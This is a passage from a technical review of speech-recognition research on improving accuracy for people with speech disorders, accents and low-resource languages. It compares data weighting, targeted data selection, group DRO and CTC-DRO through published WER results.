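In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) started from Google's Universal Speech Model, a recogniser with two billion parameters whose training data included no disordered speech. They repeated its training on about 100,000 hours of transcribed speech, this time adding 1,158 hours from Project Euphonia, Google's collection of disordered speech. The added recordings were of 1,246 people reading short phrases aloud. The training data had no labels marking which recordings were disordered.

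They tried five sampling weights for the new recordings, each time leaving the other datasets' weights unchanged and then rescaling all the weights to add up to 1. The test set contained recordings of 199 other people reading phrases that were not in the training set. Speech-language pathologists had rated how severe each person's disorder was.

| Weight of disordered speech | Mild | Moderate | Severe | US English test | LibriSpeech, harder test set |
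|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none added) | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.001 | 9.7% | 26.5% | 44.5% | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.01 | 8.2% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 23.1% | 33.8% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% | 13.6% | 4.8% |

At a weight of 0.1, WER fell by about a third at every level of severity and did not rise for typical speakers. Average WER over 18 other languages stayed at 19.4%. Although the added recordings were all prompted phrases, WER also fell by 26% in relative terms on spontaneous conversations recorded by 29 people with speech disorders.

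Part of the gain came from longer training. Tobin and colleagues trained the model for 300,000 steps, while the original recipe stops at 100,000. At 100,000 steps, the improvement on both kinds of disordered speech was only about 20%.

Tobin and colleagues don't report the sum of the original weights, so the weights are hard to convert into shares of the draws. If the sum was 1, a weight of 0.01 gave disordered speech about 1% of the draws, close to its natural share of the hours. The 0.01 row would then be a test of pooling, and pooling would account for about three-quarters of the best improvement at each level of severity. The remaining quarter would come from upsampling the recordings about eightfold, at a weight of 0.1.

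### Why too much weight harms the favoured group first

A high weight on disordered speech hurt recognition for people with mild disorders more than for typical speakers. When Google raised the weight from 0.1 to 1, WER for the mild group rose from 7.3% to 10.3%, while WER on US English didn't change. At a weight of 10, WER for the mild group was higher than if Google had added no disordered speech, and WER on US English had risen by only 0.1 points.

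Overfitting is the likely reason. On the same assumption about the original weights, a weight of 10 gives disordered speech 91% of the draws, so the model trains on each of those recordings about 80 times as often as it would if the data were sampled in natural proportions. A network with two billion parameters can memorise the voices of 1,246 speakers and the phrases they read. The 100,000 hours of other speech still supply 9% of the draws, with little repetition, and the model already recognised that speech well after its earlier training.

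Memorised phrases do the most damage when a new recording resembles the training recordings. A person with a mild disorder reading a short household command sounds much like the training set, so the model may well output a phrase it memorised. That output is always wrong, because no test phrase occurs in the training set. People with severe disorders run the same risk, but the original model got nearly half their words wrong, and what the new model learned about their speech still outweighed the harm. Tobin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

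A later experiment shows how strongly such models learn the sentences themselves. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, fine-tuned a public recogniser on about 950 hours from the Speech Accessibility Project, a large collection of speech from people with disorders, and tested it on 124 new speakers. On sentences that other people had read in the training set, the character error rate fell from 16.2% to 2.6%, a relative reduction of 84%. On new sentences it fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, a relative reduction of 35%.

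Familiar sentences are also often short commands. When Nguyen and colleagues compared recordings of similar length, the difference was smaller, with an error of 4.9% for familiar sentences and 8.3% for new ones. That is still large enough to mislead anyone who tests on the prompts they trained on. Projects that record disordered speech tend to reuse prompts, so heavy upsampling repeats both the voices and the wording.

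The results at a weight of 10 also show that gap measures can mislead. Compared with adding no data, the absolute WER gap between severe and mild disorders fell from 37.4 to 27.5 points, and worst-group error fell from 48.1% to 42.6%. The model looks fairer by both measures, but it became less accurate for people with mild or moderate disorders.

### How close one shared model comes to a personal one

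A developer can also fine-tune a separate model on each user's recordings. Tobin and colleagues compared such personal models with their shared model on 1,134 recordings. The personal models used an older and much smaller network, with about 140 million parameters.

| Network | Without disordered speech | With other people's disordered speech | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 38.2% | 26.4% | 11.3% |
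| Large | 28.8% | 17.5% | not tested |

Tobin and colleagues calculate that adding disordered speech closed 64% of the gap between the large network's original WER and that of the personal models, but this compares two different networks. A personalised version of the large network would presumably have had a WER below 11.3%. Within the small network, adding other people's speech closed 44% of the gap, which is a fairer estimate of how far a shared model can replace a personal one.

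Personal models require recording hundreds of phrases, which can be exhausting or impossible for the people who need them most. Speech also changes as a disease progresses. Tobin and colleagues expect that a shared model may be good enough for many people with mild disorders, but that some people with severe disorders will still need a personal model.

Training on other people's speech can reduce the amount that each user has to record. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) compares two ways to train a personal model for people with dysarthria, a disorder in the control of the speech muscles. A model trained on typical speech and then on 256 of one person's recordings had a WER of 36.99%. A model that was also trained on other people with dysarthria before the personal recordings needed only half as many of them, 128, to reach a similar WER of 36.43%,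 though both error rates are high.

Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest a smaller benefit from including a speaker's own recordings in the training data. On new sentences, fine-tuning removed 46% of the errors for people whose other recordings were in the training set and 35% for people who were not in it. This difference may overstate the benefit, because the test recordings of people in the training set came from the same sessions as their training recordings. However, the model was trained on more than a thousand people rather than personalized to one, so no single voice could have had much influence on it.

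### Mixing disordered and standard speech from the start

Tobin and colleagues started with a model that already recognised speech well. In *Speech Recognition with LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning*, another Google team, Nagpal, Venugopalan and colleagues (2025), instead taught Gemma 2B, a language model trained on text, to transcribe speech. They converted each recording into a series of symbols, 25 per second, from a set of 1,024. These replaced the 1,024 rarest entries in the model's vocabulary, so the model could process sound in the same way as text.

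They trained it on LibriSpeech audiobooks, on Euphonia's disordered speech and on mixtures of the two. The best mixture was 30% disordered and 70% standard speech:

| Training | WER, disordered speech | WER, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech only | 70.9% | 17.1% |
| 30:70 mix | 50.4% | 17.2% |
| 30:70 mix, then more training on disordered speech only | 57.1% | 22.9% |
| 30:70 mix, then reinforcement learning on disordered speech | 41.0% | 20.2% |

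Nagpal and colleagues give no WER for training on disordered speech alone, but they describe the results on new recordings as extremely poor. The loss on held-out disordered speech was also higher than with the mix. Training on the mix therefore helped people with speech disorders, even though the audiobooks were recorded by people without them, and worsened results for audiobook readers by 0.1 points. The two collections each hold about 1,000 hours, so natural proportions would have been close to 50:50. The researchers also tried that ratio but chose the one with less disordered speech.

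More training on disordered speech alone then raised WER for both groups, by 6.7 points for speakers with disordered speech. With dialects and home conversations, by contrast, fine-tuning on the target group after pooling worked best. This may be because those models were fine-tuned on new recordings or for a short time, whereas this one had already trained on the same disordered speech until its WER stopped falling. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for transcripts with fewer errors instead of raising the probability of each correct word, lowered WER on disordered speech by another 9.4 points but raised it by 3 points on LibriSpeech.

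Nagpal and colleagues acknowledge that all these error rates are far higher than those of an ordinary recogniser. The design may also have put disordered speech at a disadvantage. The researchers derived the 1,024 sound symbols from LibriSpeech alone, so the set may lack symbols for sounds that are rare in clear speech.

Standard speech is much less useful to a model already trained on it. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) describes fine-tuning existing recognisers for a person with dysarthria, using that person's recordings from before and after the illness. Adding the earlier, typical recordings to the later ones did not generally improve recognition of the dysarthric speech, but adding artificial speech that imitated the dysarthria often did. The untrained Gemma learned the basic link between sound and text from audiobooks, whereas these recognisers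 had already learned that link and still had to learn how the illness affected speech.

The trade-off is sharper for aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. In *AS-ASR*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the smallest English version of Whisper on 11,200 recordings. They varied the share of recordings from people with aphasia between 10% and 90%, and the rest were TED talks. As the aphasic share rose, WER fell steadily for people with aphasia but rose gradually for TED speakers.

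One of Bao and colleagues' mixed models cut WER on aphasic speech from 75.5% to 45.4% and barely changed WER on TED talks (11.7% before, 11.6% after). The size of the gain on aphasic speech is doubtful because they had GPT-4 rewrite the aphasic transcripts in standard English before training. If the test transcripts were rewritten the same way, part of the improvement came from learning how GPT-4 paraphrases, not from recognizing the words correctly.

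### The Speech Accessibility Project

Google can't share the Euphonia recordings, so most other researchers rely on the Speech Accessibility Project. The University of Illinois runs it with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and recruits people who have Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, or who have had a stroke. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used an early release of 415 hours of speech from 524 people. None of the test speakers or their sentences appeared in the training data.

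The winning team reached a WER of 8.1%, compared with 17.8% for a large version of Whisper without fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Parakeet, a public recogniser from NVIDIA, and averaged the parameters from several points in training. The six leading systems that Zheng and colleagues describe were all public recognisers fine-tuned on the project's speech. But 10 of the 22 teams did no better than untuned Whisper, even with access to the project's data.

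Nguyen and colleagues entered the second competition, in 2026. Their best system had a character error rate of 7.8%, about half the organisers' baseline of 15.3%. To see who gained, they sorted 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed them, then compared the original Parakeet model with a fine-tuned version. These are the results on new sentences:

| Whisper's character error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Errors removed |
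|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Error fell most, in both absolute and relative terms, for the speakers who had the highest error to begin with. If the test had included sentences used in training, the error in the bottom row would have fallen from 56% to 16%, making the system look almost twice as good as it is on new text. On new text, nearly a third of the characters are still wrong for the speakers with the highest error.

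Neither competition isolates the effect of disordered speech as well as Tobin and colleagues' experiment, because fine-tuning on the project's recordings also teaches a model the project's transcription style and types of prompts. A control model fine-tuned on typical speakers reading the same prompts would show how much of the improvement comes from training on disordered speech.

The averages from the two years aren't comparable either. People with Parkinson's disease supplied 76% of the test speech in the first competition but were only 13 of the 193 test speakers in the second. After fine-tuning, Nguyen and colleagues found a lower error rate for speakers with Parkinson's disease (4.8%) than for those with cerebral palsy (8.5%), so the second test is probably harder.

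### Does the added speech help anyone else?

Tobin and colleagues describe adding disordered speech as a "win-win" and cite a small improvement on LibriSpeech's harder test set, from 4.6% to 4.5%, as a possible benefit to typical speakers. This is very weak evidence, because the figures are rounded, so the true difference could be anything up to 0.2 points, and the researchers don't report repeated training runs. The other three tests of typical speech did not improve. The gain also disappeared at a weight of 0.1, the setting that most improved recognition of disordered speech.

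If the gain is real, it may come from the extra 1,158 hours of English rather than from the speech disorders. About an eighth of the added speakers had speech that the pathologists rated as typical. Training a second model with the same amount of extra typical speech would have settled this. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that adding disordered speech, over a wide range of weights, does not make recognition worse for typical speakers on average.

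Results from the first Speech Accessibility Project competition suggest that training on speech from people with one disorder may help systems recognize speech from people with another. People with Parkinson's disease supplied 73% of the training speech, and people with four other conditions supplied the rest. Yet the top five systems reduced WER more for ALS, from 16.9% to an average of 7.4%, than for Parkinson's disease, from 17.1% to 10.1%. Speakers with ALS may have benefited from the large amount of Parkinson's speech. Zheng and colleagues propose instead that the ALS speakers in the test set differed less from one another. Nobody trained a model without the Parkinson's recordings, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

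In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper only on speech from people with Parkinson's disease and tested it on TORGO, a small collection with eight speakers who have cerebral palsy or ALS. WER was 10.7% on new speakers with Parkinson's disease and averaged 39.6% across the eight TORGO speakers, ranging from 2.1% to 76.4%. They call this a surprising degree of generalisation, but they don't give Whisper's WER on TORGO before fine-tuning, so training on the Parkinson's recordings may have lowered WER for these speakers, raised it or left it unchanged.

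In studies that report results from before fine-tuning, fine-tuning on one group has sometimes badly harmed results for others. *S-DiverSe* (2026) tests recognisers on everyday recordings of Spanish speakers with speech disorders. Fine-tuning on two existing collections of impaired speech improved results on one of them, but full fine-tuning raised the WER of Whisper's largest version above 100% on the everyday recordings. WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. Adding ordinary Spanish sentences from Common Voice made results on the everyday recordings worse, apparently because clean read speech differs so much from them.

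Olufemi and colleagues found the same with languages. They fine-tuned a multilingual recogniser on 18 of their 19 African languages and tested it on the one left out. Fine-tuning raised WER by 6 to 47 points for every language they held out this way. The recogniser had learned these languages in pre-training, and fine-tuning on the others seems to have partly undone that learning.

Forgetting probably explains most of the contrast with Tobin and colleagues' results. They kept the original 100,000 hours in the training data, so the model kept training on typical speech while it learned disordered speech. In the other two experiments, the model trained only on speech from the chosen groups. A developer who wants to help one group without harming the rest should therefore add its speech to the general training data, or at least keep some general data in the fine-tuning set.

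None of these studies reports results for older people without a speech disorder, or for speakers with particular accents, before and after adding disordered speech. Both groups could plausibly benefit, since age also affects the voice and an accent can also make words harder to recognise. But an average over all US English speakers, like the one in Tobin and colleagues' table, could hide a gain or a loss for either group.

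### Adding speech for the worst-served subgroups

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew in advance which group they wanted to help. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Data Selection for Bias Mitigation in Speech Models*, used the model's errors to identify groups. Their software searches a labelled dataset for combinations of characteristics with unusually high error rates. The characteristics include gender, age, speaking rate, pauses and recording length. In LibriSpeech, the subgroups with the highest error rates included long recordings of women speaking a medium number of words, and short, fast recordings with little silence.

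They then trained a second, small model to predict whether a new recording belongs to one of these subgroups. It uses the recogniser's confidence and the sound of the recording, so new speakers don't have to give their age or gender. The labelled dataset that defines the subgroups must still include this information.

For speech recognition, they fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on 83,211 LibriSpeech recordings and held back another 20,803 as a pool of possible additions. Overall WER was 8.05% before they added anything. The table compares ways of choosing from the pool when they targeted the five worst subgroups:

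| Recordings added | Number | Overall WER | WER of the worst subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 12,026 | 7.14% | 17.52% |
| Those the model had transcribed wrongly | 12,026 | 6.34% | 15.01% |
| Those predicted to belong to the worst subgroups | 12,026 | 6.32% | 9.33% |
| Everything | 20,803 | 6.31% | 12.24% |

Adding 58% of the pool lowered overall WER as much as adding all of it, and the worst subgroups did better. Choosing the recordings that the model had got wrong lowered overall WER just as much but helped the worst subgroups much less. Among the methods that need no labels, grouping recordings by sound, which Amazon researchers devised, came second on the worst subgroups, with a WER of 11.19% against 11.04% for a method based on the recogniser's confidence.

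The reported harm from adding the full pool is doubtful. The full pool contains the same 12,026 chosen recordings plus 8,777 others. The others reduce the chosen recordings' share of the training set by only about 8%, yet the worst subgroups' WER rose by 31%. In Tobin and colleagues' experiment, raising the weight of disordered speech tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, changed the WER for severe disorders by 11%, so a slight dilution is unlikely to have a larger effect. Across three training runs per model, the full-pool results varied more than the others, but not enough to explain the 31% rise.

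Two papers also report different amounts of added data for the same result. A longer article, *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2025), uses actual labels to select recordings and reports an overall WER of 6.31% after adding 6,715 of them for the two worst subgroups. The paper discussed above gives 7.22% for the same method with about that many recordings, and 6.31% with 12,026. The figure of 12,026 is more plausible, because in that paper WER falls steadily as the researchers add more speech.

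The longer article also compares adding data with changing the weights. Reweighting each recording by its subgroup's excess error lowered overall WER from 8.05% to 5.71%, without any recordings from the pool. Favouring recordings chosen at random also lowered it, to 6.74%, so more than half of the improvement did not come from favouring the right subgroups. It may have come from the altered training procedure.

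The case for selective addition is stronger in intent classification, where a model only has to pick which of a few dozen commands someone gave. Koudounas and colleagues' first version of the method, from 2024, covered only this task. On a set of English voice commands, adding 223 chosen recordings to 18,506 cut the share of misunderstood commands from 8.4% to 5.2%, while adding all the available recordings cut it only to 6.6%. Speech recognition must handle any sentence, so it gains more from variety. On LibriSpeech, adding data from only the two worst-performing subgroups left overall WER at 7.25%, almost a percentage point higher than adding everything.

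### Choosing accented speech on a small budget

Transcription is often the main expense, and a developer may have plenty of untranscribed recordings without knowing which accents they contain. *DITTO* (Kothawade, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to choose which recordings to transcribe. The developer supplies 20 untranscribed examples of the target accent. The program measures how similar each available recording is to these examples and keeps adding the most useful one to the selection until the time budget runs out. One version uses only similarity. Another also makes sure that the selection covers all the examples, so that it doesn't fill up with near-duplicates.

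Kothawade and colleagues tested their selection method, DITTO, by adding 20.5 minutes of speech to the training of a recogniser first trained on LibriSpeech. For English with an Assamese accent, WER fell from 27.1% to 18.1% with DITTO and to 21.5% with a random selection from eight Indian accents. For Chinese-accented English, it fell from 30.7% to 25.1% with DITTO and to 28.3% with random selection. Random selection needed about 80 minutes of speech to match what DITTO achieved with 17 or 18, and the researchers conclude that DITTO is three to five times as efficient.

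Nearly all of that advantage comes from finding the right accent. DITTO's selections for these two accents were almost entirely in the target accent, compared with only about a sixth of a random selection. Eighty minutes of random speech therefore contained about 13 minutes of the target accent, less than DITTO used. Someone who already knows the speakers' accents could probably do about as well by picking recordings of people with the target accent, but the study doesn't make that comparison.

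The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much speech in other accents helps. The random selection reached the same WER with about 13 minutes of the target accent and 67 minutes of other accents, while DITTO needed 17 or 18 minutes of the target accent. The 67 minutes of other accents therefore lowered WER about as much as another 4 or 5 minutes of the target accent would have.

An accident in the experiments allows a more direct check. When the researchers asked for both Rajasthani and a second accent, on a budget of 41 minutes, the version that looks only at similarity twice chose nothing but Rajasthani:

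| Speech added | WER, Rajasthani | WER, Assamese | WER, Manipuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 27.1% | 53.1% |
| 41 minutes of Rajasthani only | 13.2–13.3% | 25.6% | 48.9% |
| 41 minutes at random from eight accents | 16.2% | 20.4% | 42.5% |

Training on Rajasthani-accented speech lowered WER by 1.5 points for the Assamese accent and 4.2 points for the Manipuri accent, so recordings of one accent helped with others. A mixture that included some speech in those accents helped them far more. The transfer may not be due to accent, though. The recogniser had been trained only on audiobooks, so any recordings from the new collection could have helped it adapt to the microphone or the type of sentence. Each accent in the collection also comes from a single speaker, who appears in both the training and the test recordings, so the gain from a group's own speech is the gain from training on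 the test speaker's voice.

The Manipuri results also show a weakness in selecting by similarity. The Manipuri speaker had by far the highest WER, but this speaker's recordings differed more from one another than the other speakers' recordings did, so the program found fewer close matches. When selecting for both Manipuri and Rajasthani, even the version designed to share the budget fairly gave Manipuri only 2.7% of the selection. Manipuri WER was then 47.2%, nearly five points higher than with random selection.

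## Experiments in which the training algorithm sets the weights

Tobin and colleagues tested five weights for disordered speech, retraining a recogniser with two billion parameters for each one. This is feasible when favouring one group, but six groups with five candidate weights each give more than 15,000 combinations. Some researchers therefore set the weights with the training algorithm, which adjusts them during a single run according to how badly the model performs on each group.

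### How group DRO updates the weights

The best-known method of this kind is group DRO. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: the largest of L(A, θ), L(B, θ), …

As before, L(A, θ) is the average loss on A's recordings. Sagawa and colleagues rewrite this objective as a weighted sum,

q(A) × L(A, θ) + q(B) × L(B, θ)

in which the weights q can't be negative and must add up to 1. The weights that make this sum as large as possible put everything on the group with the highest loss, which gives back the original objective. Training therefore alternates between moving the weights to increase the sum and moving the model's parameters to decrease it.

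To update the weights, the program multiplies each one by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and then divides by the total so that they add up to 1 again. Suppose that η is 0.1, both groups start with a weight of 0.5, and their losses are 0.5 and 1.5 (invented numbers):

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Multiplier, e^(0.1 × loss) | 1.051 | 1.162 |
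| Weight × multiplier | 0.526 | 0.581 |
| Weight after dividing by the total (1.107) | 0.475 | 0.525 |

The program then updates the model. It adds 0.475 times A's average gradient to 0.525 times B's and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the weighted loss. If B's loss then falls towards A's, the multipliers become more alike, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal. The procedure added less than 5% to training time in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

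Group DRO averages the loss within each group, so weighting the groups equally amounts to training on a balanced mix. When group DRO starts from equal weights, it begins with this balanced mix and adjusts it during training.

The method works as intended only if extra weight lowers B's loss. Suppose B's recordings are so noisy that its loss stays 1 above A's whatever the model does. Each update then multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by e^0.1. B has 73% of the weight after 10 updates and more than 99% after 50, by which point the model is learning almost nothing from A.

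### Why loss is a poor guide to error in speech

In *CTC-DRO*, a study of multilingual recognition, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) show that this failure is common with the CTC loss. The loss is higher when the symbol sequences that spell the transcript have a lower total probability. Each sequence's probability is a product with one factor per time step, so it shrinks as the recording gets longer. Longer recordings have more valid sequences, but usually not enough to make up for this.

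Suppose, for simplicity, that only one sequence spells the transcript and that the network gives the right symbol a probability of 0.95 at every step. The loss is then 5.1 for a recording of 100 steps and 25.6 for one of 500, although the network is equally good at both. If two groups' losses differed by that much, the ratio of their weights would grow by a factor of about 170 within 2,500 updates, even with η at 0.0001, the smaller of the two step sizes that Bartelds and colleagues tried.

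The lowest loss a model can reach also differs between languages, because of the language itself, the speakers and the recording conditions. Ideally, the program would compare how far each group's loss is above its own minimum, but nobody knows those minimums for speech.

Bartelds and colleagues saw group DRO give extra weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings and was among the best-recognised languages. The damage to languages with short recordings is visible in their results for one set of six languages, each with an hour of training speech. The last three columns give character error rates:

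| Language | Average recording | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min Nan | 2.6 seconds | 60.8% | 86.6% | 56.8% |
| Czech | 4.0 seconds | 8.4% | 20.6% | 10.5% |
| Polish | 7.5 seconds | 3.6% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Spanish | 8.1 seconds | 1.8% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Mandarin | 10.4 seconds | 52.4% | 48.6% | 46.1% |
| Romanian | 12.6 seconds | 13.3% | 16.7% | 17.9% |

Min Nan, a Chinese language, had the highest error and the shortest recordings. Group DRO raised its error by 26 points, though the method should have helped this language most. Error rose by 12 points for Czech, which had the next shortest recordings, and by no more than 4.4 points for any other language.

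A group's loss can also be misleadingly low. Once a model has memorised a small group's recordings, group DRO reduces the group's weight even if new speakers from that group still get poor results. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. On their bird photographs, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The speech experiments below don't include this correction.

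### Length-matched batches and a smoothed update

CTC-DRO makes two changes to group DRO. The first is in how it measures a group's loss. Every batch comes from a single language and contains about 50 seconds of audio, which is about 19 recordings of Min Nan or 4 of Romanian. The program adds up the losses in each batch instead of averaging them, so it compares languages on equal amounts of speech. It updates the weights only after processing at least one batch from every language.

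Bartelds and colleagues also tried the simpler method of dividing each recording's loss by its length, which made group DRO perform worse. The worst-language error in the table above rose from 86.6% to 91.5% when they divided by the number of time steps, and to 170.7% when they divided by the number of symbols in the transcript. They explain that the division also shrinks the gradients of long recordings, which contain the most information. They report no variant that divides the loss only when updating the group weights and leaves the gradients unchanged, so a simple fix of that kind may still work.

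The other change is to the update itself. CTC-DRO multiplies each weight by

e^(η × loss / (q + α))

where q is the group's current weight and α is a constant. A group that already has a large weight gets a smaller increase for the same loss. In the example with losses of 0.5 and 1.5, set α to 0.1 and keep the losses fixed. Group DRO would move all the weight to B. The smoothed update stops when A has 0.2 and B has 0.8, because 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.1) and 1.5 / (0.8 + 0.1) are both 1.67, so both weights grow by the same factor.

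In general, the weights settle where q + α is proportional to the loss, provided that every group keeps some weight:

q(g) = L(g) × (1 + Gα) / (sum of all groups' losses) − α

G is the number of groups. A small α makes the weights nearly proportional to the losses, while a very large α turns the method back into group DRO. The method can stop protecting a group before α gets that large. In the two-group example, the formula gives A a weight of exactly 0 when α is 0.5.

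Length matching and smoothing were both necessary. On a set of six languages that included Japanese, the error on the worst language was 57.5% with the full method, 84.6% without length matching and 102.1% without smoothing. Removing smoothing made the model useless for all six languages, with an average error of 97.9%.

### Results on five sets of languages

Bartelds and colleagues took their data from ML-SUPERB 2.0, a benchmark that covers 141 languages. They drew five sets of six languages at random, each with two languages that existing models recognise well, two that they recognise badly and two in between. Each language had one hour of training speech and 10 minutes of test speech. For two of the sets, they repeated the experiment with all the speech in the benchmark. They fine-tuned two networks, MMS and XLS-R, each already trained on more than 400,000 hours of untranscribed speech.

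The baseline was ordinary training with the same length-matched batches. The table gives the character error rate of the worst language:

| Set | MMS: baseline | MMS: group DRO | MMS: CTC-DRO | XLS-R: baseline | XLS-R: group DRO | XLS-R: CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 86.6% | 56.8% | 64.9% | 78.4% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 49.4% | 55.5% | 44.4% | 68.8% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 32.2% |
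| 4 | 24.0% | 21.8% | 18.4% | 29.7% | 25.6% | 24.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% | 114.8% | 92.9% | 71.5% |
| 1, all data | 67.5% | 96.3% | 62.8% | 92.1% | 90.8% | 67.5% |
| 2, all data | 66.9% | 105.4% | 48.1% | 97.2% | 102.9% | 51.4% |

CTC-DRO had the lowest error on the worst-performing language in all 14 comparisons. Group DRO raised this error above the baseline in seven of them and raised the average error in all 14.

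The headline results are relative reductions of up to 47.1% in worst-language error and up to 32.9% in average error. Both come from the bottom right of the table, where the baseline got almost every character of Cantonese wrong. Cantonese accounts for about four-fifths of that fall in average error. The median reductions over the 14 comparisons are about 21% for worst-language error and 11% for average error.

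Even the smaller figures may be optimistic, because they come from single training runs. Bartelds and colleagues trained with four random starting points on sets 1 and 3. On set 1, CTC-DRO lowered the mean worst-language error by 2.1 points for MMS and 17.9 points for XLS-R, but the XLS-R baseline varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. On set 3, the mean error fell by 0.7 points for MMS and rose by 1.5 points for XLS-R, and CTC-DRO had the lower error in only half of the runs with either network.

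The choice of which model to report also favoured CTC-DRO. For the baseline, the researchers reported the version with the lowest loss on held-out speech. For group DRO and CTC-DRO, they reported the version that most improved the worst-performing language on held-out speech. Choosing the baseline the same way might have narrowed the difference.

With an hour of data per language, the error of the best language in each set averaged 3.0% in the baseline, 3.7% with CTC-DRO and 6.6% with group DRO. Bartelds and colleagues conclude that CTC-DRO doesn't significantly harm the best language (p = 0.19), but a test on ten pairs of results can easily miss a relative increase of this size. When they used all the data, the averages were 7.1% for the baseline and 7.0% for CTC-DRO.

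Looking only at the best and worst languages also hides what happened to those in between. There are 60 results for single languages in the one-hour experiments, and CTC-DRO raised the error in 34 of them. On set 5 with MMS, the average improved from 26.0% to 24.3%, yet five of the six languages got worse:

| Set 5, MMS | Baseline | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|
| German | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| English | 11.1% | 15.4% |
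| Hebrew | 30.2% | 39.2% |
| Japanese | 90.0% | 57.5% |
| Russian | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| Spanish | 7.2% | 9.3% |

Someone who cares most about the worst-served language may well accept this trade, since a Japanese transcript with 90% of its characters wrong is useless. But more than half the characters in the improved transcript are still wrong, and German transcripts have twice as many errors as before.

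With more languages, error can rise for some that have little data. In a test with 18 languages and all available data, CTC-DRO lowered XLS-R's worst-language error from 95.5% to 72.9% but raised the error for 13 of the languages. Error rose from 7.5% to 26.4% for Swati, a language of southern Africa with recordings from only one corpus, and from 9.4% to 21.1% for Guarani, from South America. A method that sets weights according to the loss gives more weight to groups that are hard to recognise, whether or not they have little data.

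### Fine-tuning on 26 accents of English

Group DRO has also had mixed results with accents. In *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper and SeamlessM4T, a speech recognition and translation model from Meta, for 26 accent groups by training small adapters on top of the existing models. They used 40 hours of conversation from the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus.

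Besides ordinary fine-tuning and group DRO, they tested a combined loss with four parts. It adds the ordinary average loss to the group DRO loss, at equal strength, and includes two small penalties. One discourages overconfident predictions. The other, invariant risk minimisation, encourages the model to rely on patterns that hold under all conditions. The table gives the average of the 26 groups' WERs:

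| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 58.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 24.1% |
| Whisper medium | 61.1% | 31.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| Whisper small | 67.8% | 32.9% | 38.3% | 30.3% |
| Whisper base | 65.5% | 38.7% | 44.3% | 33.7% |
| Whisper tiny | 96.0% | 48.9% | 51.4% | 41.0% |
| SeamlessM4T large | 65.3% | 29.4% | 28.1% | 27.1% |
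| SeamlessM4T medium | 67.2% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 29.0% |

Swain and colleagues report that the combined loss lowers the large Whisper's WER by 34.2 points, a 58.7% relative reduction, compared with a model never trained on these conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same recordings, pooled and unweighted, achieves 31.6 of those points. The combined loss adds the other 2.6, a 9.7% relative reduction from ordinary fine-tuning. For the large SeamlessM4T, the corresponding relative reductions are 58.5% and 7.8%.

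Even the smaller gain isn't purely an effect of weighting, because the combined loss includes the two penalties. The group DRO column isolates weighting better. Its average WER is 2.5 to 6.6 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the size of Whisper. The absolute gap between the best and worst accents also widened for four of the five sizes, including the large model, where it grew from 30.1 to 37.6 points.

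SeamlessM4T is the exception. Group DRO lowered the medium version's average error rate by 13.7 points and the gap by 12.6. But fine-tuning with only the penalty on overconfidence, which uses no groups or weights, gave an average of 28.3%, close to group DRO's 26.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning of this model probably went wrong in some way that either method could prevent, such as overfitting.

The combined loss improves the average for all seven models, which is unlikely to be chance. It doesn't reliably make the groups more equal, since the gap widened for every size of Whisper except medium. The figures for single accents are also uncertain. Forty hours split among 26 groups is about an hour and a half each, before setting any aside for testing, so an accent's WER may depend on a few conversations.

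### Weighting single recordings without group labels

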